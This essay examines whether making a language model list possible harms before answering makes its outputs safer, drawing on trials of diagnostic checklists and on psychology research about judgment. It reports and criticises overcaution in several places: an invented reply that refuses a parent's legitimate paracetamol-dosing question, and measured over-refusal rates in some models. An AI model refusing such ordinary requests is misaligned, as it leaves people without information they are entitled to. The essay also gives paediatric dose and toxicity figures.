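# Does Making a Model List Possible Harms First Reduce Unsafe Outputs?

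## What harm listing is and why it might work

Harm listing means making a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, write out the ways an answer could cause harm before it writes the answer. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is dangerous to a small child. Ordinarily the model answers or declines straight away. With harm listing, it might first write that the parent could mistake the danger threshold for a safe limit, or that somebody could use the figure to hurt a child. Developers hope that writing the list will make the reply safer. Doctors do something similar in a differential diagnosis, where they list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

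The list usually appears in the reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its final answer. There are three ways to get it there, and the simplest is an instruction in the prompt. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tells the model to list specific ways a query could lead to harmful or incorrect output, explain the consequences, set itself constraints and then answer. The model itself doesn't change, so anyone can add or remove the instruction.

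Supervised fine-tuning is additional training in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. Here, each example contains a request, a harm list and an answer, often written by a stronger model. After this training, the model writes harm lists without being told to. Developers can then add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score need not depend on the list. Kim and colleagues score only the final answer, so an output that lists irrelevant harms still gets the top score if its answer is safe.

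### What it gets confused with

Several other methods also have the model write text between the question and the answer. In free step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought, the model chooses what to write about, whereas harm listing requires it to write about possible harms. Given the paracetamol question, a model reasoning freely might convert milligrams per kilogram into tablets and never mention risk.

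A reminder to be safe encourages caution without naming a harm. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested several such reminders on models that reason before they answer. SafePath puts a short safety primer at the start of the reasoning trace, and SafeRemind inserts cautionary phrases when the model seems about to settle on a decision. In both cases the model still has to work out what to be careful about.

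Reciting a written policy is more specific, but the developer wrote the policy before the request arrived. STAR-1, another method in the same study, trains a model on about a thousand examples whose reasoning is based on safety policies. The trained model matches the request to a rule, such as one that allows dosing advice on ordinary medicines. Harm listing starts from the request instead, so the model may identify a danger that no policy writer foresaw, but it may also list one that isn't real.

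The last of these related methods is checking an answer after drafting it, when the model already has a draft to justify or correct. Kim and colleagues stress that their model has to state harms and constraints "before the final answer exists", when it can still write any answer.

The line between harm listing and neighbouring methods is not sharp. Ri and colleagues also tested R1-ACT, which trains models on traces that include an explicit assessment of whether the request is harmful. If that assessment came with reasons, it would come close to a harm list. Results from these neighbouring methods are therefore evidence about harm listing, but weaker evidence than direct tests of it.

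### One request, three answers

The parent's question has a real answer, and it is more awkward than it looks. For children under 12 the recommended dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every four to six hours, at most four times a day, according to *Comparison of Three-Bag Method Acetylcysteine Versus Two-Bag Method Acetylcysteine*, a review of treatments for paracetamol poisoning. The review defines toxicity in children as a single dose above 200 mg/kg, or smaller amounts over a longer time, down to 100 mg/kg a day for three days or more. (*Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, a review of liver damage from medicines in children, notes that some favour a single-dose threshold of 150.)

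For a 12 kg child, one proper dose is 180 mg and the single-dose danger line is 2,400 mg, more than thirteen times as much. The three-day danger line is only 1,200 mg a day. A parent who ignores the limit of four doses a day and gives the correct dose every four hours, day and night, gives 1,080 mg a day, just under that line.

In the first of three invented replies, the model makes no list. It writes that a single dose above about 200 mg/kg is dangerous, calculates that this is 2,400 mg for a 12 kg child, and suggests keeping the bottle out of reach. The reply is accurate but covers only single doses, so it wrongly reassures a parent who has been giving a feverish child repeated doses for three days, never more than a spoonful or two at a time.

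In a useful list, the model first writes that the reader may mistake the single-dose figure for a safe limit, that a cold remedy in the same cupboard may contain the same drug, and that the child may already have swallowed too much. It adds that someone could want the number to do harm, but that the number is in public medical references and the question reads like a worried parent's. The reply then gives the normal dose and the limit of four doses, explains that repeated doses become dangerous at much lower amounts, warns about combined products, and tells the parent to ring a poison centre at once if the child may have had too much. These concerns are sensible, since KidsHealth's *How to Care for Your Child After They Took Too Much Acetaminophen* traces many overdoses in young children to caregivers who were confused about the dose or gave two medicines containing the drug.

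The third reply follows a list that pushes the model to refuse. The user could be planning to poison a child, hiding an overdose or thinking of self-harm, or could misread the answer. Each of these is possible and gives the model a reason to refuse, but none comes with an estimate of how likely it is. So the model declines and suggests a doctor. Refusing has a downside, because prevention starts with teaching parents, according to a discussion of these overdoses on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that a model should not default to refusal merely because one reading of a prompt is unsafe, and compares safety reasoning that is cautious throughout to a "rubber-stamp".

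The useful list changed the content of the answer, while the other list made the model refuse. Refusing is sometimes right, though. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents a test set of dangerous medical requests and notes that they can look like legitimate consultation, education or emergency response. The right reply is a refusal for some of them, and caution or a redirection to clinical help for others.

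### Two errors

A model can fail by fulfilling a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The harmful compliance rate (often called the attack success rate) is the share of harmful requests it fulfils, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Ri and colleagues argue that a safe and helpful model needs both to be low, and their measurements show why one rate is not enough to judge a model. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% of a deliberately hard set of harmful prompts, compared with 86.9% for Qwen3-8B, but it refused 44.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 6.0% for Qwen3-8B.

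A program that prints "I can't help with that" whatever the user types has a harmful compliance rate of zero. So does a model that refuses exactly the harmful requests and answers everything else. A test containing only harmful requests can't distinguish the two, however many it includes. Telling them apart requires harmless requests, preferably ones that look a bit alarming.

Early safety testing mostly looked for models that were not safe enough. *XSTest* (2023) tests for the opposite fault, refusing safe prompts that a model should answer. *CLINIC* (2025) applies the same idea to medicine. It generates safe clinical questions, similar to the parent's, around words such as "overdose" and "fatal", including requests to define the lethal dose of morphine.

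One real model came close to the refuse-everything program. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on harm lists that all ended in refusals, and it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. It also refused 98% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) found something similar with questions close to the parent's. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, they gave eight models 230 everyday questions about adult doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen. The models had to answer yes, no, or that the question left out something they needed. "A model can appear safer simply by being more hesitant", they write. Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses, the lowest rate of the eight, but only 21.6% of the permitted ones. The researchers then added a checklist to the prompt covering the drug's strength, earlier doses, elapsed time and missing information. GPT-5.4-mini's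 approval of prohibited doses fell from 22.8% to zero, but its overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, below the 32.2% it would have scored by answering yes every time.

So harmful compliance can fall for two reasons. The model may have become better at discrimination, that is, at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Or its threshold, the level of apparent risk at which it refuses, may have dropped, so that it refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

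Models show very little over-refusal on routine medical questions to begin with. *HealMed* (2026) collected 400 answers per language in nine languages and found refusals in 0.06% of GPT-5.4's answers and none of Gemini-3-Flash's. It counted only replies that declined and gave no substantive information, so a vague answer with one useful fact and a referral elsewhere would not count as a refusal. Still, on questions like these, a harm list has almost no refusals to remove and could easily add some.

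### Why doctors are a fair comparison, and where they stop being one

A doctor in a busy clinic has to work from an incomplete story in a few minutes, much as a chatbot usually has to work from one message for a user who expects a reply in seconds. Both can err in either direction. A doctor, for example, can miss a disease or send a healthy person for unnecessary tests and treatment. Researchers have long run controlled trials of aids to diagnosis, although AHRQ still judges the evidence on checklists to be relatively thin.

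AHRQ sorts these checklists into two kinds. A content checklist names specific possibilities or features to check, such as causes of breathlessness or the heart rate on an electrocardiogram. A process checklist gives general advice on thinking, with items like "what else can it be?" Harm listing falls somewhere between them. The instruction is as general as a process checklist because it doesn't name the harms to look for, but the model's list is specific to the case, like a differential diagnosis. If a developer supplied the harms to consider, the prompt would become a content checklist.

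Where the items come from may matter a good deal. A content checklist can supply knowledge, or it can prompt a doctor to use knowledge she already has, and Kousar and colleagues tested these separately on their eight models. A sheet of drug facts raised accuracy in all eight, by a median of 3.7 percentage points, but made six of them worse at detecting missing information. The checklist named things to check but, like harm listing by itself, supplied no facts. It reduced wrongful approvals in all eight models and left median accuracy about the same.

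The comparison with medicine is imperfect because developers can train a model on tens of thousands of completed lists, and a hospital can't train a doctor that way. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on roughly 30,000 examples in 27 hours of GPU time. Training on lists might therefore help models even if printed checklists don't help doctors.

A model's list may also have little to do with what drives its answer. Ri and colleagues used the internal state of four models at the first token (roughly, the first word) of the reasoning trace to predict whether each model would eventually refuse. These predictions, made before the model had written any visible reasoning, scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doctors rationalise too, but one who writes down "pulmonary embolism" can at least be expected to order the scan, whereas we can't assume that a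 model will act on the harms it lists.

In diagnosis, the patient also either has the disease or does not, and a later test can often show which. But whether the paracetamol question is harmful depends on who is asking and why, which the model cannot check. Some users also disguise their requests to get past the model, which patients seldom do with their symptoms when they see a doctor.

### The argument in four premises

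The case for harm listing needs all of the following to hold.

1. Listing brings up harms that the model would otherwise have missed.
2. The model weighs the listed harms properly.
3. The weighing changes the answer.
4. The gain exceeds the cost in refusals and time.

The claim about missed harms is easy to believe for the parent's question, because a quick answer is likely to leave out the danger of repeated doses. Kim and colleagues suspect that larger models contain knowledge about harms that ordinary prompting fails to draw out. The claim is much harder to believe for blatant requests, since a model that helps someone build a bomb has presumably not overlooked the danger. If that is right, listing should help most where the harm is subtle and least on crude test prompts, which many current models already refuse.

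A list of possible harms is probably not enough for a model to weigh an answer's risks and benefits properly. The list covers the ways an answer could do harm, so it leaves out the harm of keeping a parent uninformed unless the model adds it. The format also doesn't require probabilities, so a one-in-a-million poisoner gets one line, the same as a tired father who misreads a label.

The weighing must also affect the answer. Kim and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B has to suggest a strong chemical reaction using kitchen items. Given a bare list of three risks, the model still described mixing bleach and vinegar, while warning never to try it. When the list also explained the consequences of each risk, the model suggested baking soda and lemon juice instead. This one example can't show whether the model failed to weigh the bare risks or weighed them and wrote the same answer anyway,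 because the output would look the same. A lower harmful compliance rate also doesn't prove that a model weighed the risks, because a model that has simply learned to refuse more will have a lower rate even if the first three premises are all false.

Whether the drawbacks of listing are acceptable depends heavily on how many requests are harmful. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that listing cuts harmful compliance by 20 percentage points and raises over-refusal by 5. Then the model fulfils 20 fewer harmful requests and refuses 495 more harmless ones, or about 25 for each harmful request it stops. That might be worthwhile if the 20 requests were about nerve agents, but not if they were about paracetamol. The model also has to write a list for all 10,000 requests, though 99% of them are harmless.

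## What trials of diagnostic checklists found

Doctors miss diagnoses they could have thought of, much as a model might miss a harm it knows about. Schiff and colleagues (2009) collected 583 diagnostic errors reported by doctors, and the most common cause was that the doctor never considered the right diagnosis. In 100 errors that Graber and colleagues (2005) studied, the leading cause was premature closure, or settling on one explanation and no longer looking for others. Specialists who misdiagnose a serious condition rarely do so because they lack detailed knowledge of it, according to *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt*, which bases this on Graber's work.

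Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed checklists to reduce diagnostic errors. Pilots and nuclear plant operators had used checklists to reduce errors, and hospitals had adopted them in operating theatres and intensive care. Ely and colleagues described a general checklist with advice on how to think, a list of possible diagnoses for each common symptom, and a list of common pitfalls in diagnosing particular diseases.

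Other researchers think that doctors go wrong mostly because they don't know enough. Zwaan and colleagues (2017) reviewed the records of consecutive patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, including those whose doctors had made no mistake, and found that lack of knowledge was the main cause of poor decisions.

Records of past errors can't easily show whether doctors lacked knowledge or failed to use it, because a doctor who says "I never thought of it" may know the disease well or may barely have heard of it. An experiment can better separate the two. Telling doctors to list alternatives should be enough if they have the knowledge and fail to use it, but if they lack it, somebody has to supply the list. Kim and colleagues suspect that large models, like doctors who overlook a disease they know, have knowledge of harms that ordinary prompting doesn't draw out. Harm listing depends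 on that suspicion being right.

### Listing a diagnosis and choosing it

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested both remedies in one experiment. They gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients each, all short of breath and played by the same actor. For each patient, the student watched a 30-second video, ordered as many of 30 tests as she liked, and typed in a diagnosis.

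Thirty students, the controls, did only that. Another 31 also had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. The remaining 29 had the same instruction but were also given an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses. Each student's list contained the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients, and the researchers warned the students that it might not be there.

| Condition | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Final diagnosis right | Time per case (min:s) | Confidence (10 to 100) |
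|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no list written | 49% | 2:59 | 59 |
| Told to list alternatives | 69% | 53% | 3:28 | 65 |
| Also given a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 3:52 | 73 |
| Also given a list without it | 66% | 43% | 4:20 | 68 |

The students who had to make their own lists are the closest match to a model that lists harms, and they did barely better than the controls. The 95% confidence interval for their gain runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 14, so a modest benefit is still possible. Only the ready-made list that included the right diagnosis clearly helped. Results were slightly poorer with the ready-made list without the right diagnosis, but that may be due to chance (p=0.60).

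The table also shows that a list can fail in two ways. Students who made their own lists left the right diagnosis off 31% of the time. They included it the other 69% of the time but gave it as their final answer only 53% of the time, so in roughly 16% of cases they listed the right diagnosis but chose another. Nearly a quarter of the lists that contained the right diagnosis therefore led to a wrong one. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the other. Similarly, a model could list the relevant harm and still weigh it badly.

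When a ready-made list included the right diagnosis, it mostly helped students get that diagnosis onto their own lists, where it appeared 89% of the time. They still got a quarter of these cases wrong. When the ready-made list lacked the right diagnosis, students wrote it down nearly as often as those with no ready-made list (66% against 69%) but chose it less often (43% against 53%). This suggests that 17 wrong suggestions interfere more with choosing the right diagnosis than with remembering it, but the finding rests on only 87 cases, and I would not put much weight on it without a repeat.

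Either ready-made list raised students' confidence by about ten points. Students whose list lacked the correct diagnosis were more confident than the controls but no more accurate, so a doctor's feeling that a list helped is poor evidence that it did. Both lists also took more time, and the one without the correct diagnosis added 81 seconds to a three-minute case. None of the conditions changed how many tests students ordered.

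The instruction to list may have been too weak. Students who followed it wrote down 3.7 diagnoses on average, about as many as people in earlier studies considered without any prompt. Kämmer and colleagues suggest that a better prompt might specify how many alternatives to find, how to find them and how to test them. Some students probably also lacked the necessary knowledge. The hardest case was an unstable ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. It appeared on 45% of the lists, and only 28% of students diagnosed it. For pneumonia, the easiest case, the figures were 98% and 91%. A language model can write twenty harms as easily as four and was trained on far more text than a fourth-year student has read, so it may have less trouble with listing, but it would still have to choose among the harms it listed.

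All six patients were ill, and the doctors only had to work out which illness each one had. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether lists lead doctors to diagnose disease in healthy people, which would be the equivalent of a model refusing harmless requests.

### Fourteen doctors and a hundred real patients

AHRQ's table of checklist trials has only one from a clinical setting, which Ely and Graber published in 2015. It included 100 patients and 14 doctors at the University of Iowa, five in the emergency department and nine in a same-day clinic. Seven doctors worked as usual. The other seven took the history, examined the patient and reported a diagnosis, then read aloud a card listing possible causes of the patient's main symptom, 22 on average, usually with the patient listening. A month later an investigator reviewed the records and phoned 62 of the patients to check whether the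 diagnosis had proved correct.

The doctors with cards had a mean error rate of 11.2%, against 17.8% for the others. That would be a useful improvement if it were real, but there were only 17 errors in all. The p-value was 0.46, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up nearly half the time even if the cards did nothing. Ely and Graber calculated that a proper test would need 230 patients in each group, but their groups had 53 and 47.

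During the visits, doctors with cards considered an average of 4.3 diagnoses before reading them and 6.5 afterwards, while doctors without cards considered 3.4. Yet only one doctor replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one. That doctor had attributed a patient's swollen legs to kidney failure but, after reading the card, blamed two of the patient's medicines. The swelling went away when the patient stopped taking them.

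One correction among 53 patients accounts for about two percentage points of the gap between the groups. The rest must come from something else, such as chance or doctors thinking harder because they knew they would get a card. A longer list is therefore weak evidence of a better decision, and a developer who finds that a model now mentions six harms instead of three has learned little about whether its answers are safer.

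Emergency doctors with cards made errors in 19.1% of cases, and those without in 45.0% (p=0.04). But this compares three doctors with two, Ely and Graber picked out the subgroup only after the trial, and at least three of the emergency "errors" may not have been errors. The investigators also assumed that the ten patients they couldn't reach had received the right diagnosis, which may have hidden a benefit, since eight of those ten came from the group without cards.

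The cards caused little apparent harm. Reading one took 80 seconds on average, only one patient had an extra test, and no doctor gave up a correct diagnosis.

### Easy cases

Medical students in Japan did worse on easy cases after reading a checklist. Shimizu and colleagues (2013) gave 188 students five written cases and asked for the three most likely diagnoses, first after a quick reading and then again after each of two checklists. One had general questions, such as whether the student had taken a complete history. The other listed possible diagnoses for the symptom, with more than thirty for upper abdominal pain.

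In the group that read the general checklist first, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 60% to 62% after that checklist, then to 67% after the list of diagnoses. In the group that read the list of diagnoses first, the share rose from 53% to 59% after that list, then to 60% after the general checklist. No group looked at the cases again without a checklist, so some of the gain may come from having more time to think.

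The lists were also unusually favourable, because they contained the right diagnosis for all five cases and marked it both as one not to miss and as one that doctors frequently miss. Accuracy still fell on the two easiest cases, a threatened heart attack and a bleed around the brain. The same students had answered the same cases a few minutes earlier, so some of them must have abandoned a correct diagnosis.

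In Iowa, however, no doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis, and Kämmer and colleagues found that a list containing the right answer helped with both easy and hard cases. AHRQ thinks checklists probably help more in complex cases, because there is more room for improvement, but calls the evidence inconclusive. It also points out that doctors often can't tell in advance which cases are simple. A developer who wanted a model to list harms only for difficult requests would also have trouble identifying those requests in advance.

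### Checking named features

Reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, suits a checklist better than most diagnosis does, because the same features need checking every time. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013) asked 15 cardiology fellows with at least eight years' experience of reading ECGs to read 12 difficult ones in their usual way. The fellows then rechecked six without any aid and six with a checklist covering heart rate, rhythm, enlarged chambers, signs of poor blood supply and the intervals between beats and waves.

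When the fellows rechecked tracings without the checklist, they corrected a net 3 of 148 errors, about 2%. With the checklist they corrected 26 of 134, or 19%, but took 63 seconds per tracing instead of 35. Even with the checklist, the number of errors stayed the same in 66 of 89 tracings and rose in four.

Reviews of the field often report a more favorable result from this experiment. AHRQ reports an average of 0.39 errors with the checklist and 1.04 without. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, a systematic review by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, reports a fall from 279 errors to 70. The figures in each pair aren't directly comparable. The 279 errors are those that remained from 178 first readings after fellows rechecked them and corrected a few. The 70 are those that remained from only about 90 first readings, after a larger number of corrections.

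On first readings alone, the fellows made 1.58 errors per tracing without the checklist and about 1.07 with it. This drop of about a third is still substantial, but the fellows always did the checklist readings last and on different tracings, so practice may explain part of it.

Checklists also helped in some later trials. Al-Khafaji and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Sibbald's group in which ECG readers corrected 27% of their errors with a checklist and 4% without. They also describe a trial by Kok and colleagues, using chest X-rays with several abnormalities, in which a checklist raised the share of abnormalities that readers found from 41.9% to 50.1%.

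Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) reported a later, larger trial in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*. They randomly assigned 40 first-year residents and 21 cardiology fellows to the ECG checklist, a checklist about biases in thinking, or no checklist. Each participant read 20 ECGs and then reviewed the readings. Neither checklist did significantly better than none. Across all three groups, participants changed only 97 of their 1,220 readings, and those readings averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after.

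The easier material may explain the difference from 2013. The experienced readers made only 0.60 errors per ECG this time, so there was much less to correct. Similarly, crude harmful requests leave little for a harm list to improve.

In another of Sibbald's experiments, on examining the heart, residents' accuracy rose from 46% to 51% with a checklist, but according to AHRQ the checklist worked only if they could obtain more information while using it. This may limit how much harm listing helps. A doctor who thinks of a heart murmur can listen again, but a model that considers that the user might be a poisoner can only reread the same message or ask the user, who could lie.

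### General advice on how to think

Process checklists have done worse. The SLOW checklist asks doctors whether they are sure, what is missing from the data, what if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be. The last question is about as close as medicine comes to asking for a list of harms. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested the checklist online with ten cases, most of them written to lead doctors into a particular mistake. Doctors who had to use SLOW after each case got 2.8 right on average, compared with 3.1 in the control group (p=0.49).

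The trial was weak. O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted 168 participants in total and recruited 300, but about three quarters dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving about 37 in each group. People using SLOW also took hardly any longer than the others, so some may have clicked through the questions without thinking.

In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students talked through the cases aloud, most of them with SLOW. They liked it, and O'Sullivan and Schofield thought it made the participants' plans safer even when the diagnosis was no better. That could matter for chatbots, because a warning about repeated doses helps the parent who asks about paracetamol whether or not the model has guessed why he is asking. But the interviews did not measure safety objectively, and the researchers themselves worry about explaining away a negative trial.

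Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017) tested a similar checklist, TWED, in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*. TWED covers threats to life or limb, what else the problem could be, the evidence, and anything in the surroundings or the doctor's mood that might distort the decision. Forty-eight final-year students in Malaysia learned to use it and 40 did not. On a 30-minute test the two groups scored about the same, with medians of 18.65 and 18.15 out of 30 (p=0.159).

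When Chew and colleagues split the test in half, students using the TWED checklist did better on the first five cases (9.15 against 8.18) but no better on the last five. Several said they spent too long on the early cases and had to rush the rest. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it only after the main comparison failed to show a benefit. Al-Khafaji and colleagues report that an earlier TWED study with five cases found a clear gain, 18.5 points against 12.5 out of 50.

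Teaching doctors about their biases has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about such errors made fewer of them when diagnosing bipolar disorder in children from written cases. Sherbino found no such benefit from training medical students in similar strategies. Training can help, but these results don't justify assuming it will, and the same caution applies to fine-tuning a model on harm lists.

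### Arguing for and against each diagnosis

Mamede, Schmidt and their colleagues developed a more demanding exercise called structured reflection. A doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but doesn't see. She does the same for each alternative, then ranks all the diagnoses. An instruction to list alternatives only helps the doctor remember the right diagnosis, but reflection also makes her compare it with the alternatives, the step at which Kämmer's students lost so many correct answers.

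The results are better than for general advice, but modest. A trial that Mamede and colleagues published in 2008 found that reflection improved accuracy on difficult cases but not on simple ones. In 2010 they found that second-year residents who had recently come across a disease tended to diagnose it in patients with similar symptoms, and that reflecting on those cases afterwards made their diagnoses more accurate. Sibbald's group describes the effects across these trials as small but reasonably consistent, and adds that reflection takes a lot of effort and doesn't work when doctors choose which cases to reconsider.

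Reviewers mostly agree that reflection helps. In *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (2016), Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues concluded that guided reflection was among the strategies that helped consistently. Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2020), drawing on Prakash and colleagues' review of 44 studies, singles out reflection as the only approach with demonstrated success. But in 2018 Lambe, Hevey and Kelly reported that guided reflection had no effect on accuracy when they tested it on medical students.

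The useful part of a list of possible harms is the evidence against each one. The useful list in the paracetamol example included some of this evidence, but an instruction only to list harms doesn't require any.

### How firm is the difference between content and process?

AHRQ considers content checklists, which supply the specifics, more promising than process checklists, which leave the specifics to the doctor. Most of the individual trials fit that view, but the difference is less certain than it looks.

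Only two of the studies AHRQ covers directly compared the two kinds of checklist. Shimizu and colleagues found a benefit from the list of diagnoses and none from the general checklist, while in 2019 Sibbald and colleagues found no benefit from either. Al-Khafaji and colleagues sorted checklists slightly differently, separating those that direct doctors to perform tasks, such as measuring an interval on an ECG, from those that direct their thinking. Task checklists reduced errors in five of seven studies, and thinking checklists in four of ten. With so few studies, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Four of the five studies in which task checklists reduced errors also came from Sibbald's group, so the five results are not fully independent.

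The results also seem to depend on study design. In the same review, four of the five studies that compared doctors before and after using a checklist found an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did. The randomised trials deserve more trust because improvements in before-and-after studies can come from practice or a second look rather than the checklist.

Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, did a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 2,732 participants. After they excluded three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, reasoning tools of all kinds improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.29. This means an average doctor with a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one, where 50% would mean no effect.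 Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups and could not identify anything that made a tool work better. The best overall estimate therefore supports a small benefit from these tools, but it doesn't establish that content checklists work better than process checklists.

The benefit may be even smaller in ordinary practice. AHRQ notes that most experiments used students or residents, difficult cases and compulsory checklists, whereas working doctors see many simple cases and use checklists inconsistently. Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage et al., 2019) reviewed 27 years of research on methods that clinicians had tried with real patients, and only four of the 26 studies it found involved checklists. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a January 2026 review, still recommends checklists to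 prompt doctors to question a first diagnosis, but acknowledges that they have drawbacks.

Kämmer's experiment suggests that whether a checklist supplies the right answer matters more than whether it covers content or process. Both ready-made lists were content checklists, but students did well only with the one that contained the correct diagnosis. A model asked to list harms has to come up with them itself, like the students who listed their own diagnoses, whose gain of four percentage points was doubtful at best. A developer could supply the harms instead, but no list covers everything, an objection that Kämmer and colleagues also raise about lists of diagnoses. The harms a developer forgets to include are also likely to be the ones a model most needs help noticing.

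## How a list can distort judgment

A model that identifies the right harms still has to weigh them. Harm listing is based on the assumption that writing the harms down improves this weighing, or at least doesn't make it worse. Psychologists have tested versions of this assumption on people since the 1970s, with mixed results.

### When thinking of alternatives helps

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that telling people to consider possibilities that contradicted their beliefs corrected their bias more than telling them to be unbiased. This held in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. A safety reminder resembles the instruction to be unbiased, whereas a harm list gives the model a specific task.

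In *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered general-knowledge questions by choosing between two answers and stating the probability that they had chosen correctly. Some first had to write down every reason for and against both answers and rate the strength of each. Their stated probabilities then matched their accuracy more closely, and a second experiment suggested that the reasons against the chosen answer accounted for most of the improvement. Listing opposing reasons also weakens anchoring, the tendency for judgments to stay close to whatever was presented or written down first. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a suggested value influenced experts less after they had listed arguments against it.

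Arkes and colleagues gave physicians a case history and told some of them which diagnosis had turned out to be right. When it was one of the two least likely diagnoses, those who had been told were two to three times as likely to favour it as those who hadn't. This is hindsight bias, the feeling that one would have predicted an outcome one already knows. The usual remedy is to look for reasons the outcome might have been different. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports that this can reduce the bias but doesn't eliminate it, citing a later study by Arkes among others.

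In most of these experiments, people benefited from arguing against something they already believed. A harm list has a similar role when a model is about to answer, because it supplies arguments against answering. If the model is already inclined to refuse, the list only adds reasons to refuse, and considering the opposite would mean listing innocent reasons for the request.

### Explaining a harm makes it seem likelier

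People who explain how something might happen come to think it is more likely. In 1977, Ross, Lepper and colleagues had people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explain why a patient might later have done something, such as dying by suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The readers knew the event was hypothetical, but they still rated it more likely afterwards.

In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested a way to undo this. In one experiment, 115 baseball fans read reports on the seven teams in a division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos, one of the favourites, would finish first. Before giving the estimate, most had to explain an imagined Expos win, and some then had to explain a win by another team.

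| What the fans explained beforehand | Average judged chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

One plausible alternative was enough to remove most or all of the bias. But explaining a victory by the Marlins, a new team that hardly anyone expected to win, made no significant difference.

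Another experiment suggests why a second explanation works. Hirt and Markman asked students whether people who take risks make better firefighters, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 13 (much better). Students who explained why risk-takers would be better averaged 10.1, those who explained why risk-takers would be worse averaged 5.9, and those who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Students who explained two different possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they were. If they had been averaging their two explanations, the choice of explanations would have mattered. In their written reasons, they also mentioned possibilities they hadn't been asked to explain, so the second explanation seems to have got them thinking more widely.

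*InvThink* prompts a model to list each harm and explain its consequences. If models react as people do, explaining the consequences should make the harms seem more likely than they are and lead to more refusals. The remedy would be to have the model also explain how the request could be innocent. For the paracetamol question, the obvious explanation is a worried parent. Any innocent explanation for a request for nerve agent instructions would be far-fetched, so it should do little to lower the judged risk, which is what a developer would want.

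### Naming harms one by one

People also judge something more likely when its parts are named. Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is

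P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate the next step with homicide. "Homicide" describes the same deaths as "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", but the longer description generally has at least as much support. If H is the short description and H₁ and H₂ are its parts, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

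Naming the parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make those they already had in mind more prominent.

The parent's question about paracetamol can illustrate this with invented numbers. If "this answer will lead to harm" has a support of 2 and "it won't" has a support of 8, the judged risk is 2/10, or 20%. The model then names three harms: a misread dose (support 1.5), a second medicine containing the same drug (1.5) and a deliberate poisoning (1). The total support for harm can now rise to as much as 4, which would raise the judged risk to 4/12, or 33%, although the model has no new information about the parent. If the model also names the ways the answer could turn out well, and this doubles the support for "it won't" to 16, the judged risk falls back to 4/20, or 20%.

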